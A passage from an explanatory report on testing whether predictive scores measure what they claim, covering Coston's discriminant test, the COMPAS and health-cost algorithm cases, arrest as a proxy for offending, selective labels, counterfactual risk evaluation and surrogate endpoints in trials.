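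Coston objects that AUC averages over many cut-offs nobody would use, and that comparing AUCs by eye leaves too much to interpretation. The first objection is fair, and an organisation with a fixed number of places should also look at the people it would select. An analyst can address the second by calculating a margin of error for the difference between two AUCs.

Redoing the COMPAS comparisons requires the base rates in the dataset that the news organisation ProPublica compiled. Of the 7,214 defendants in the dataset, 21.2% were under 25 and 51.2% were African-American, according to *Lab*, an online exercise on predicting recidivism. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) gives the dataset's two-year re-arrest rate as 45.1%.

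The next table sets the reported gaps in log loss beside the gaps that a useless score would produce. A plus sign means a lower loss for the impermissible outcome. (For gender, the calculation assumes a split of about 57% to 43%, which the published precision figures suggest.)

| Score and impermissible outcome | Result of Coston's test | Reported gap | Gap for a useless score | AUC, permissible | AUC, impermissible |
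|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, race | no pass | +0.50 | +0.44 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Admissions, gender | pass | −0.03 | +0.01 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Admissions, high income | no pass | not given | +0.41 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| COMPAS, under 25 | no pass | +0.14 | +0.17 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| COMPAS, race | borderline | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The verdict on admissions and race holds. The AUC for race is far above that for any permissible outcome, and the gap in log loss is larger than base rates explain. Squared errors also support it. The model trained on bar passage, which ranks people almost identically to the original model, had a squared error of 0.045 for race, at least 20% below that of a base-rate forecast. The original model's squared error for first-year grades was 0.2375, only 5% below that of a base-rate forecast.

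The adversarially trained model comes closer to passing. Its AUC is 0.64 for race, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for grades and 0.65 for bar passage. The evaluation data include only about 330 non-white students, so the margin of error on the race AUC is roughly ±0.03. The model still wouldn't pass, but the training evidently achieved much more than the unchanged p-value suggests.

**Admissions and gender.** The pass survives too. The model can't tell men from women, and it does predict grades somewhat.

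**Admissions and income.** This verdict is reversed. The AUC of 0.54 for high income is well below the 0.65 for grades, even allowing for a margin of about ±0.03, so the model predicts grades better. An admissions office that took the original result at face value might have looked for a bias toward rich applicants that its model mostly doesn't have.

**COMPAS and age.** COMPAS no longer fails the test here, but it doesn't clearly pass either. A useless score would have produced a larger gap than COMPAS did, so COMPAS improves on the base-rate forecast by more for re-arrest than for age. The correlation in the revised paper is also higher for re-arrest (0.36) than for being under 25 (0.24). These correlations correspond to about 13% and 6% of the variation. But being under 25 is the rarer outcome, which puts it at a disadvantage in both comparisons.

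The two AUCs differ by only 0.013, and the margin of error for that difference would be about ±0.02 even if the evaluation data had included all 7,214 defendants. Among the tenth of defendants with the highest scores, 73% had a new arrest and 33% were under 25, each about 1.6 times the share among all defendants. The evidence is inconclusive, and a p-value of about 1 is misleading.

**COMPAS and race.** The two base rates are so close to 50% that they hardly affect the comparison, so the discrepancy between the p-values remains unexplained. The comparison is still fragile, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* finds that a processing error inflated the re-arrest rate, which should be 36.2%. At that rate, a useless score would have a log loss of 0.65 instead of 0.69. Correcting the error would therefore change the result by about 0.03, as much as the whole reported gap, even if COMPAS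 ranked defendants just as well. The error has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it should barely change the AUC.

An analyst could keep the structure of Coston's test but subtract the base-rate forecast's loss from each person's loss before comparing outcomes. A random number would then have differences of about zero and would no longer pass. Testing the average of these differences, for example by resampling the data, would be better than testing their signed ranks, because the signed-rank test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically. With rare outcomes, there are usually many small differences in one direction and a few large ones in the other.

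### A pass that the definition rules out

The test for several permissible outcomes has a separate problem, which would remain even if all base rates were equal. Suppose that for every employee of the retail chain, the score's loss for the day shift is higher than its losses for sales and for staying two years, but lower than its loss for complaints. The day shift then has an average rank of 3 out of 4, well above 2.5, so the chain passes even though the score predicts the day shift better than it predicts complaints.

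But the score predicts who works day shifts better than it predicts who draws complaints. Coston's definition requires a score to predict every permissible outcome better than the impermissible one, so this score shouldn't pass.

The average rank can hide even larger differences between employees. If the day shift were the best-predicted outcome for 49% of employees and the worst-predicted for 51%, its average rank would be 2.53. With 4,000 employees, that average would give a p-value below 0.05.

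This happens because the null hypothesis, that the four losses are interchangeable, is too narrow. Rejecting it shows only that the impermissible outcome tends to rank lower than a random one of the four would. The definition also covers cases where the impermissible outcome ranks somewhere in the middle, and the procedure doesn't protect against those.

The test is also easier to pass with a long list of permissible outcomes. A chain that struggled to pass could add "never convicted of theft" and "never injured a customer". Nearly all employees satisfy both, so recalibrated forecasts of these outcomes would have tiny losses, and the two would rank first and second for almost everyone. The day shift would then drop to third place or lower, even though the score hadn't changed.

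The chain could avoid this by running the single-outcome test, with the base-rate correction, once for each permissible outcome and passing the score only if it passes every test. It wouldn't need Holm's correction for these tests. If the score really predicts the day shift at least as well as it predicts complaints, it can pass overall only by passing that comparison by chance, and the probability of that is at most 5% however many other outcomes are on the list.

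## When a proxy is valid for one group and not another

A score can predict a reference outcome well across a whole population and still mean different things for different people. Suppose the retail chain sorts 1,000 held-out employees into three bands by score and counts how many in each band met their sales target.

| Score | All staff | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 255 of 300 (85%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
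| Middle | 180 of 300 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Low | 140 of 400 (35%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The score predicts sales well for the staff as a whole, with an AUC of 0.73 (counting ties as half). But night workers with middle scores meet their targets as often as day workers with high scores. Managers rate night workers too low because they rarely see them, and the model reproduces this error. If the chain hires only people with high scores, it will turn away night workers who would sell as well as the day workers it hires.

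Calculating the AUC separately for each shift would not reveal this, because each AUC is based only on comparisons between people on the same shift. The AUC is 0.77 for the day shift and 0.74 for the night shift, and lowering every night worker's score by the same amount would change neither figure. The chain has to compare the outcomes of people on different shifts who have the same score. Psychologists do this for admissions and employment tests, and call a difference in outcomes *predictive bias*.

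*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines *label bias* as a systematic mismatch between the label and the construct that differs across groups. By this definition, a manager's ratings have label bias if they are half a point too low only for night workers, but not if they are half a point too low for everyone.

### An algorithm that predicted medical costs

The best-known real case is the health algorithm mentioned earlier, a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's inputs and scores and what later happened to the patients.

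The care programmes give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration. Those above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor, who decided whether the programme would help.

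Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the score only with costs, its own label, would have found no bias against Black patients.

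At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

These laboratory results and measurements matter because the count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses, which depend on access to care. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, so the count may well have understated how much sicker they were.

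The score went wrong because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reason, even a model that predicted costs perfectly would give a lower score to the less costly of two equally ill patients.

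Average costs did not reveal it either. Black patients cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 compared with $7,540, because they were sicker.

### How many patients the label affected

To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next two patients were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

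No hospital could reach 46.5% this way, though, because the simulation used the conditions patients actually had the following year, which a real algorithm has to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three new models, each with a different label, on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The first three columns of figures give the share of each outcome that belonged to the 3% of patients with the highest scores. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

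| Trained on | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This is outcome cross-validation, and Guerdan and colleagues cite the study as an example. A random 3% of patients would have about 3% of the chronic conditions, so the cost model does 3.5 times as well as chance on an outcome it was not trained to predict. Someone who tested predictive validity on the whole population could reasonably report a pass.

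The differences between models within a column are mildly concerning. The cost model achieves 85% of the direct model's gain over chance for avoidable costs, but only 64% for chronic conditions. The last column is much more concerning, because the Black share almost doubles from the first model to the third. A test on the whole population can miss most of this difference, since Black patients made up only 12% of the sample.

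Doctors made many of the final decisions but did little to correct the problem. About 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level had been chosen.

### One failure or two

Besides the threat to discriminant validity described earlier, Jacobs and Wallach see a threat to predictive validity in this case, because Black and White patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. They attribute both threats to one confounding factor, unequal access to care among patients with the same needs.

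The score's correlation with race had the right direction for a measure of medical need but was too weak, so an analyst who looked only at its direction would have missed the problem. Black patients were 12% of the sample and 18% of those selected, and their average score was slightly higher than White patients' (the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th). The discriminant validity argument that this correlation runs against expectations therefore needs correction.

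Comparing totals would not have revealed the problem either. According to the study's averages, Black patients had about 18% of all chronic conditions in the sample, almost exactly their share of the selected patients. But the programme is for the sickest patients, and Black patients make up a larger share of that group.

The two readings are different tests, but here they detect the same fault. Suppose a score equals medical need, except that it is *d* too low for everyone in a group with poor access to care. Suppose also that this group's average need is higher by *D*. Then

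difference in average score = *D* − *d*

difference in need at the same score = *d*.

If people in the group have 0.7 more conditions than others on average (*D*), and 0.5 more than others with the same score (*d*), their average score is higher by only 0.2. The discriminant test detects this gap in scores, but the analyst has to know *D* to see that the gap is too small. An analyst with health records good enough to estimate *D* can usually compare health at equal scores directly. The gap in scores and the gap in health at equal scores are therefore not independent evidence against the algorithm.

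The tests can disagree when a score contains random error. Suppose *d* is zero, *D* is still 0.7, and the score has a reliability of 0.8. The groups' average scores now differ by 0.7, as they should. But because each person's score includes random error, the best estimate of their need lies between their score and their group's average. Two people with the same score in different groups would then differ in expected need by 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14 conditions, even though the score measures need the same way in both groups.

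A difference in outcomes at equal scores therefore does not prove that a measure is biased. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded that investigations using only observed measures cannot, in general, establish whether a measure is biased. In the health case, random error probably explains only a small part of the difference, because the gap at the 97th percentile was a full chronic condition and there is direct evidence that Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients.

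### Arrest as a proxy for violent crime

Courts have no direct measure of offending, so Coston's discriminant test of COMPAS, for example, had to use re-arrest as the intended outcome. Many researchers accept that drug and traffic arrests depend heavily on where the police look, so they validate risk assessment tools on arrests for violent crimes. They reason that the police have less discretion over these arrests, and that the racial mix of the people arrested roughly matches the mix that victims describe in surveys.

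In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption with a national database of individual incidents recorded by police, whether or not they led to an arrest. They used about 3.5 million violent offences from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White. The table gives the share of these offences that led to an arrest.

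| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested for every offence, though the differences for murder and rape were small. Much of the difference for other offences comes from where people live. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57% of the offenders were Black, 54% did. Within each area, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

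Fogliato and colleagues also fitted a statistical model for each offence, adjusting for the people involved, their relationship, any weapon, the time and place, and the police force. White offenders still had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery than Black offenders and 3% to 4% higher odds for assault, with no clear difference for rape or murder. However, the difference shrank or reversed when the researchers gave more weight to incidents with Black victims. They conclude that a single estimate of the "effect" of race could be misleading.

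The low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders may arise because the police put less effort into less serious crimes when the victims are Black, or because residents distrust the police and are less willing to help them. Police forces may also record crimes differently or work under different arrest laws. Some places, for example, require an arrest for domestic violence.

For a risk score, differences between places may matter as much as differences between races. Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing a simple assault that the police record. At the cities' arrest rates, the Memphis resident has about a 10% chance of arrest and the Nashville resident 22%. A model trained to predict arrests will rate the Memphis resident at less than half the Nashville resident's risk if it can tell the cities apart. If it can't, it may correctly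 give both the same score, but an auditor who checks it against arrests will find different arrest rates at the same score and may call it biased. This check only works if the reference outcome means the same thing in each group.

Low arrest rates for particular crimes cause a similar problem. Only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest, so a score trained on arrests for all violent crimes could understate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit aggravated assault.

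### Why recorded offences are also a proxy

An offence in a police record is closer to the construct than an arrest is, but the police can record only the offences they learn about. In 2019, a national survey of victims estimated that people reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police. Fogliato and colleagues add that people are generally more likely to report incidents with Black victims, and that most of the offences in their data involved two people of the same race.

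Suppose the police record 36% of violent offences by White offenders and 48% of those by Black offenders. These percentages are invented, but the study's overall arrest rates for recorded offences are 56% for White offenders and 42% for Black offenders. Multiplying the recording and arrest rates gives an arrest for about 20% of all offences in both groups. The large difference in the table could therefore appear even if offences by both groups led to arrest equally often. Equal rates would also fit the surveys in which victims describe roughly the same racial mix as the arrest records.

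Some of the variation between places may come from the records themselves. A police force that submits offences only when it makes an arrest will appear to arrest almost every offender. The data also leave out cases the police decided were unfounded, count some wrongful arrests as successes, and mostly record Hispanic people as White.

The database also can't be used to correct a risk score directly. It has no identifiers for offenders, so researchers can't follow one person's offences over the two years that many risk tools cover. Fogliato and colleagues suggest combining it with victim surveys and studies in which people report their own offences, but both have limits. Many of the self-report studies cover young people in one or two places, and their results may not apply to a 40-year-old elsewhere.

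### Changing the label

After seeing the results of the health study, the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced future costs with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

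This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the problem. But the new label included health, and the reference outcome, the number of chronic conditions, is also a measure of health. A model usually looks better on an outcome close to the one it was trained to predict, which is a mild form of criterion contamination. Blood pressure and blood sugar would have been a more independent check on the new version of the model.

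*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) also describes the number of chronic diseases as a natural alternative to cost, but warns that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. If people with poor access to care are underdiagnosed, a label based on diagnoses will repeat some of the error in the cost label.

Even a perfect record of illness might not be the right label. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that users may want to know how ill a patient would be under different circumstances, which they cannot learn from better labels alone.

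Collecting more data with the same label may do harm. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which the labels of a disadvantaged group were biased. Even when the bias was fairly weak, leaving the group out of the training data entirely could be better for its members than including them. The bias did the most damage in datasets where a person's group could be inferred from other inputs.

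### Dropping inputs

An organisation that cannot replace its label may be able to remove the inputs through which the bias enters. Leaving out race is not enough, because the health algorithm never used race and was still biased. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' smaller model, described earlier, also left out past spending and enrolled more high-need patients, judged by their chronic diseases in the following year.

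It is hard to know which inputs to drop, because the data can show how an input is related to the label but usually not how it is related to the construct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest obtaining a better outcome for a small sample of people, too few to train a model but enough to compare models with and without the doubtful inputs. If that's impossible, investigators can simulate the true outcome under a range of assumptions and see whether their choice of inputs changes, as the decision about neighbourhood did in the arrest example.

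The chain could use the mystery shoppers' reports as the small sample. If a model without shift availability agreed with those reports better than the full model did, the chain would have a good reason to drop that input.

### Predicting from criteria that experts choose

Dropping inputs is difficult when they are text. Programs often turn an essay or a reference letter into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers with no obvious individual meanings. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose starting instead with a list of things that experts consider relevant.

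The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had given each application a score between 4 and 20, which they treated as the truth. The researchers then created biased labels by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting the same from women's, and trained models on these labels. To measure a model's bias, they rewrote each application to make the applicant appear male or female and compared the predictions.

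If the label bias depends only on gender, then

model's bias = bias without the label error + 2*b* × *g*,

where *g* is how much the rewriting changes the estimated probability that the applicant is male. With ordinary embeddings, *g* was 0.91, so the models picked up almost all of the added bias. A model trained on the original scores favoured the female version by 0.67 points. With *b* = 1, the male version would therefore gain about 1.15 points (1.82 − 0.67). At *b* = 2.5, a programme that admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score would have admitted almost no women.

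With names, pronouns and other signs of gender removed from the text, a model could still predict the applicant's gender with an AUC of 0.81.

Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff to draw up 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, years in different kinds of work and how strongly a referee recommended the applicant. Language models graded every application on each measure, and the prediction model received only these grades. Its predictions hardly changed when the gender in an application was switched. At every level of added bias, the group it selected was more gender-balanced and had higher original scores than the groups the other models selected. It was worse than the other models at predicting the biased labels and better at predicting the original ones.

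The reference outcome was the admissions officers' original scores. This somewhat favours the method, because staff from the same office helped choose the measures. If the officers share a prejudice, both the measures and the scores could reflect it. Isley and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of the selected group's quality, but students' later performance on the course would be more independent evidence.

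The added bias was also a convenient one, a penalty that depended only on gender. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that real bias can affect how much weight a model gives to a legitimate qualification. If women do more public service and the officers undervalue women, a model may learn to give public service little weight. The chain could have the same problem with night workers. A list of relevant criteria would probably include experience in all-night shops and petrol stations, but a model trained on the managers' ratings could still give that experience too little weight.

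## When decisions change the outcomes

A mystery shopper can report only on people the retail chain has hired, and nobody knows how much the rejected applicants would have sold. If the chain coaches some of its staff, their sales depend on the coaching as well as on their ability. Hiring decisions therefore determine which reference outcomes are observed, and coaching decisions change those outcomes. A validity test that ignores either decision can give the wrong answer.

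### Outcomes that exist only for some people

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail to illustrate the difficulty. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases him. Universities likewise see grades only for the students they admit. The released defendants and admitted students are not random samples of everyone who gets a score.

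Selection weakens a correlation even if the chain hires on the score alone. Suppose the score correlates 0.60 with sales among all applicants, and the chain hires the top-scoring fifth. If both measures follow bell curves, the correlation among the people it hires is only about 0.33. Their scores are fairly close together, so luck accounts for more of the differences in their sales. Psychologists call this *restriction of range*.

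*Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* describes a psychology department that admitted doctoral students without regard to their scores on the Graduate Record Examination, a common entrance test. Among the 138 who enrolled, the test's correlations with academic performance ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, considerably higher than usually reported. One small department can't show how well the test works elsewhere, but the higher correlations are what we would expect if restriction of range lowers the usual ones.

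There is a standard correction. If *r* is the correlation among the people hired, and *U* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the hired people's scores, then

correlation among applicants = *rU* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²).

In the example, the hired people's scores have 47% of the applicants' standard deviation, so *U* is 2.14 and the formula turns 0.33 back into 0.60. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter around the line. It is also sensitive to *U*: if the percentage were 80 instead of 47, the formula would turn 0.33 into only 0.40. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that researchers had systematically overcorrected, and that hiring tests are related to job performance considerably more weakly than people had thought.

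The correlation between score and performance can also be higher among the people hired than among all candidates. In one simulated case in *Inverse propensity weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, it was 0.78 among employees and 0.49 among all candidates. The score was unrelated to performance within a group of poorly qualified candidates, who made up most of the candidates but a minority of the employees.

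### Selection on things the model can't see

Most employers also use information the model doesn't have. Suppose the chain interviews 1,000 applicants and hires everyone except those with both a low score and a bad interview.

| Score | Interview | Applicants | Would meet sales target | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | good | 250 | 80% | yes |
| High | bad | 250 | 40% | yes |
| Low | good | 250 | 60% | yes |
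| Low | bad | 250 | 20% | no |

Among all applicants, 60% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would meet the sales target. Among the people hired, 60% of both groups meet it, so the score appears useless. The low scorers who were hired had impressed the interviewer, and they sell better than low scorers in general.

A discriminant test can go wrong in the same way. In the table, score and interview are unrelated among applicants. But all the low scorers the chain hired had good interviews, while only half of the high scorers it hired did, so a test on employees would show a link between high scores and bad interviews.

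If the chain knows only the scores and the sales of the people it hired, it can't tell how many of the 250 rejected applicants would have met the target. The true figure for low scorers could be anywhere from 30%, if no rejected applicants would have met it, to 80%, if all of them would have. The chain therefore can't tell whether the figure is above or below the 60% for high scorers.

If the chain recorded interview results, it could compare high and low scorers who interviewed well (80% and 60%). It would still have no employees with a low score and a bad interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats both problems formally. If the decision-maker saw information that is missing from the data, the data may only narrow the answer to a range. A single estimate is possible only if the recorded information explains which outcomes are missing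 and every type of person has some chance of being selected.

When nobody can observe the missing outcomes, experts can estimate them, though their estimates are also proxies. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment determined whether doctors ever saw a recovery outcome. It uses ordinary accuracy measures when the outcome is certain and experts' judgments of what would have happened when it is not.

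### Heart patients nobody tested

The relation between a score and an outcome can reverse outside the selected group. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports this reversal with models that detect acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the condition requires an invasive examination of the arteries, so only patients whose doctors ordered one have a definite label.

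Some forms of the condition don't show up on an ECG. A doctor who sees a normal ECG usually won't order the examination unless there is another reason for concern, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood test. Patients who are examined despite a normal ECG are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model trained on examined patients can learn to associate a normal ECG with higher risk.

Schubert and colleagues showed this in a simulation. In the version below, 70% of cases are invisible on the ECG and doctors are highly selective about whom they test. The percentages follow from the simulation's published settings.

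| ECG | Share ill, tested patients | Share ill, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest signs of disease | 75% | 14% |
| Strongest signs of disease | 56% | 56% |

A model that predicted illness well among tested patients tended to rank untested patients in the wrong order, with an AUC of 0.38 (0.5 is chance). A model trained only on cases that an ECG can reveal had an AUC above 0.5 in the untested group.

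The real data came from emergency patients at a teaching hospital. Three models trained on patients who had the examination predicted who would get a stent or bypass surgery, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had neither this examination nor a stress test, the models' AUCs for predicting a serious cardiac event within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than chance.

Both the patients and the outcome differ in this comparison, so it can't show by itself that selective testing caused the reversal. In a more informative experiment, the researchers trained separate models for different forms of the condition on Chinese patients who had all had the examination, then applied them to the untested emergency patients. The model for heart attacks with a fully or almost fully blocked artery had an AUC of 0.71. The model for unstable angina, which often doesn't appear on an ECG, had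 an AUC of 0.31.

That contrast fits their explanation, but it could also have another cause. The unstable angina and heart attack labels didn't overlap in the training data, so a model trained to pick out unstable angina could have learned to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack, however the hospital had chosen its patients.

A common remedy is to reweight the data so that tested patients count for more if they resemble untested ones. In the simulation, this failed when the weights used only the ECG, but worked when they also used the information doctors relied on to decide whom to test. A hospital that wants to use this remedy therefore has to record why its doctors order tests.

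### When help makes a good score look bad

Sometimes an outcome exists for everyone, but a decision has changed it. Suppose a clinic's score separates patients well. Without help, 30% of high scorers and 5% of low scorers would have a medical emergency within a year. The clinic assigns a nurse to every high scorer, which cuts their risk by five sixths. Now 5% of each group has an emergency, so the AUC is 0.5, and an analyst who has only the scores and the emergency records will conclude that the score is worthless.

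If the nurses were even more effective and cut the risk by 90%, 3% of high scorers would have an emergency, and high scores would appear to predict lower risk. Retraining the model on these records would be a serious mistake, because the new model would stop flagging patients who are safe only because they have a nurse.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) proposes checking a score against what would have happened under a baseline decision, usually not to intervene. This outcome is *counterfactual* for anyone who received the intervention, so the analyst has to estimate it, which requires three assumptions.

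- *Consistency.* The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision actually made, and one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. Patients who share a nurse's advice with their neighbours would violate this.
- *Exchangeability.* The data include everything that influenced both the decision and the risk without help. If nurses went to patients who sounded frightened on the phone, and those patients really were at higher risk, the phone call would have to be in the data.
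- *Positivity.* Everyone had some chance of not getting help.

The third assumption fails for the clinic because it helped every high scorer, so no calculation can correct its test. Suppose instead that the clinic had enough nurses for only 80 of its 100 high scorers and chose those 80 at random. Of the 80, 4 had an emergency, and of the 20 without a nurse, 6 did, so the recorded emergency rate was 10%. But each patient without a nurse represents five high scorers, so we estimate that without any nurses there would have been 6 × 5 = 30 emergencies, a rate of 30%.

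Coston and colleagues combine this kind of weighting with a model that predicts each person's risk without help:

estimated emergencies = predicted total + weight × (actual − predicted emergencies among the unhelped).

Suppose the model wrongly predicts a risk of 20% for every high scorer. The estimate is 20 + 5 × (6 − 4), which is still 30. If the predictions are right, at 30%, but the analyst wrongly believes that 60% of high scorers had a nurse and so uses a weight of 2.5, the estimate is 30 + 2.5 × (6 − 6), again 30. The estimate is wrong only if both the predictions and the weight are wrong, in which case it is 20 + 2.5 × (6 − 4), or 25. Statisticians call such an estimate *doubly robust*. It would still be vulnerable to a missing phone call, which would bias both the weights and the predictions.

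They applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline. They trained one model on all the calls to predict whether someone would report the child again within six months. They trained another only on calls that the county had not investigated, so that it would predict the risk without an investigation. The first model did better when evaluated against observed outcomes, but the second did better when evaluated against the doubly robust estimates. By those estimates, the first model underestimated the risk to children whom an investigation had probably helped.

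In a further check against a reference outcome, placement in foster care, the first model had an AUC of 0.48 and the second 0.62. Someone who relied on the ordinary held-out test would have chosen the first model, which predicted placement slightly worse than chance.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because placement data exist only for families the county investigated. The check therefore assumes that the same factors put children at risk whether or not the county investigates. Exchangeability is also open to doubt, because a screener may hear something in a caller's voice that nobody records. Coston and colleagues consider exchangeability a reasonable assumption here, since the data cover most of what screeners use, but they acknowledge that it is untestable.

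Treatment effects can also distort comparisons between groups. In one of their examples, a school offers tutoring during the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and all who attend pass the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will seem to raise more false alarms about boys.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A proxy can predict an outcome very well even when changing the proxy has no effect on the outcome or makes it worse. This matters when people stop using the proxy to choose whom to help and start using it to judge whether the help works.

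Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) explain in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for death, and that doctors often treated them with drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing these beats prevented sudden deaths. It randomly assigned a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress.

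After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to a research summary in Journal Watch (1991). Most of the excess deaths were from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Extra heartbeats would rightly have passed a test of predictive validity against later deaths. A hospital could still use them to decide which patients to watch closely, but the trial showed that it couldn't rely on them to tell whether a drug was saving lives.

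Medical statisticians call a measure that replaces the outcome of interest in a trial a *surrogate endpoint*. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. In practice, the surrogate has to predict the true endpoint, and once we know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they received should not change our estimate of their risk of the true endpoint.

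Suppose 10% of patients with many extra heartbeats die and 4% of those with few, and a drug reduces the share of patients with many from 80% to 20%. If the extra beats captured everything the drug does, deaths would fall from 8.8% to 5.2%. If deaths rise instead, the drug must also affect patients in some way that doesn't show up in the beats, and Prentice's condition fails.

Critics usually object that almost nothing meets the condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since a drug rarely acts through a single measurable channel. The condition also applies to a surrogate and a treatment together, so a measure that works for one drug may fail for the next, and finding out requires a trial that records the true endpoint anyway.

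*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* gives a newer definition, meant for experiments on how to train AI models. A proxy outcome is construct-valid if the treatment has the same causal effect on the proxy as on the target outcome. This is looser than Prentice's condition because it doesn't matter how the treatment produces its effects, but stricter because the effects have to be equally large. If a sales course raises both the share of the chain's staff with good ratings and the share who meet their target by 10 percentage points, ratings are a valid proxy for judging that course. They are not a valid proxy for judging a move to the day shift if it raises the share with good ratings by 10 points but has no effect on the share who meet their target.

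Correlation is not part of the definition. Medical costs correlate with medical need, but Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling patients in a treatment programme can raise their costs while improving their health. A hospital that judged the programme by its effect on costs would wrongly conclude that it had increased patients' medical need.

This definition is too strict for a score that only ranks people. If the chain uses ratings only to choose among applicants, they don't need to respond to a course in the same way as sales do, but they do need to once the chain uses the score to evaluate the course.

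### How Meta checks its proxies

Meta, the owner of Facebook, often wants to know how a change affects something slow or expensive to measure, such as whether advertisers eventually pay, and uses a quicker signal instead. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software the company uses to check these substitutions at four levels.

1. *Representativity.* Do the cases with both the proxy and the real outcome resemble the whole population? If not, can weighting make up the difference?
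2. *Unit.* Does the proxy match the real outcome for individual people or accounts?
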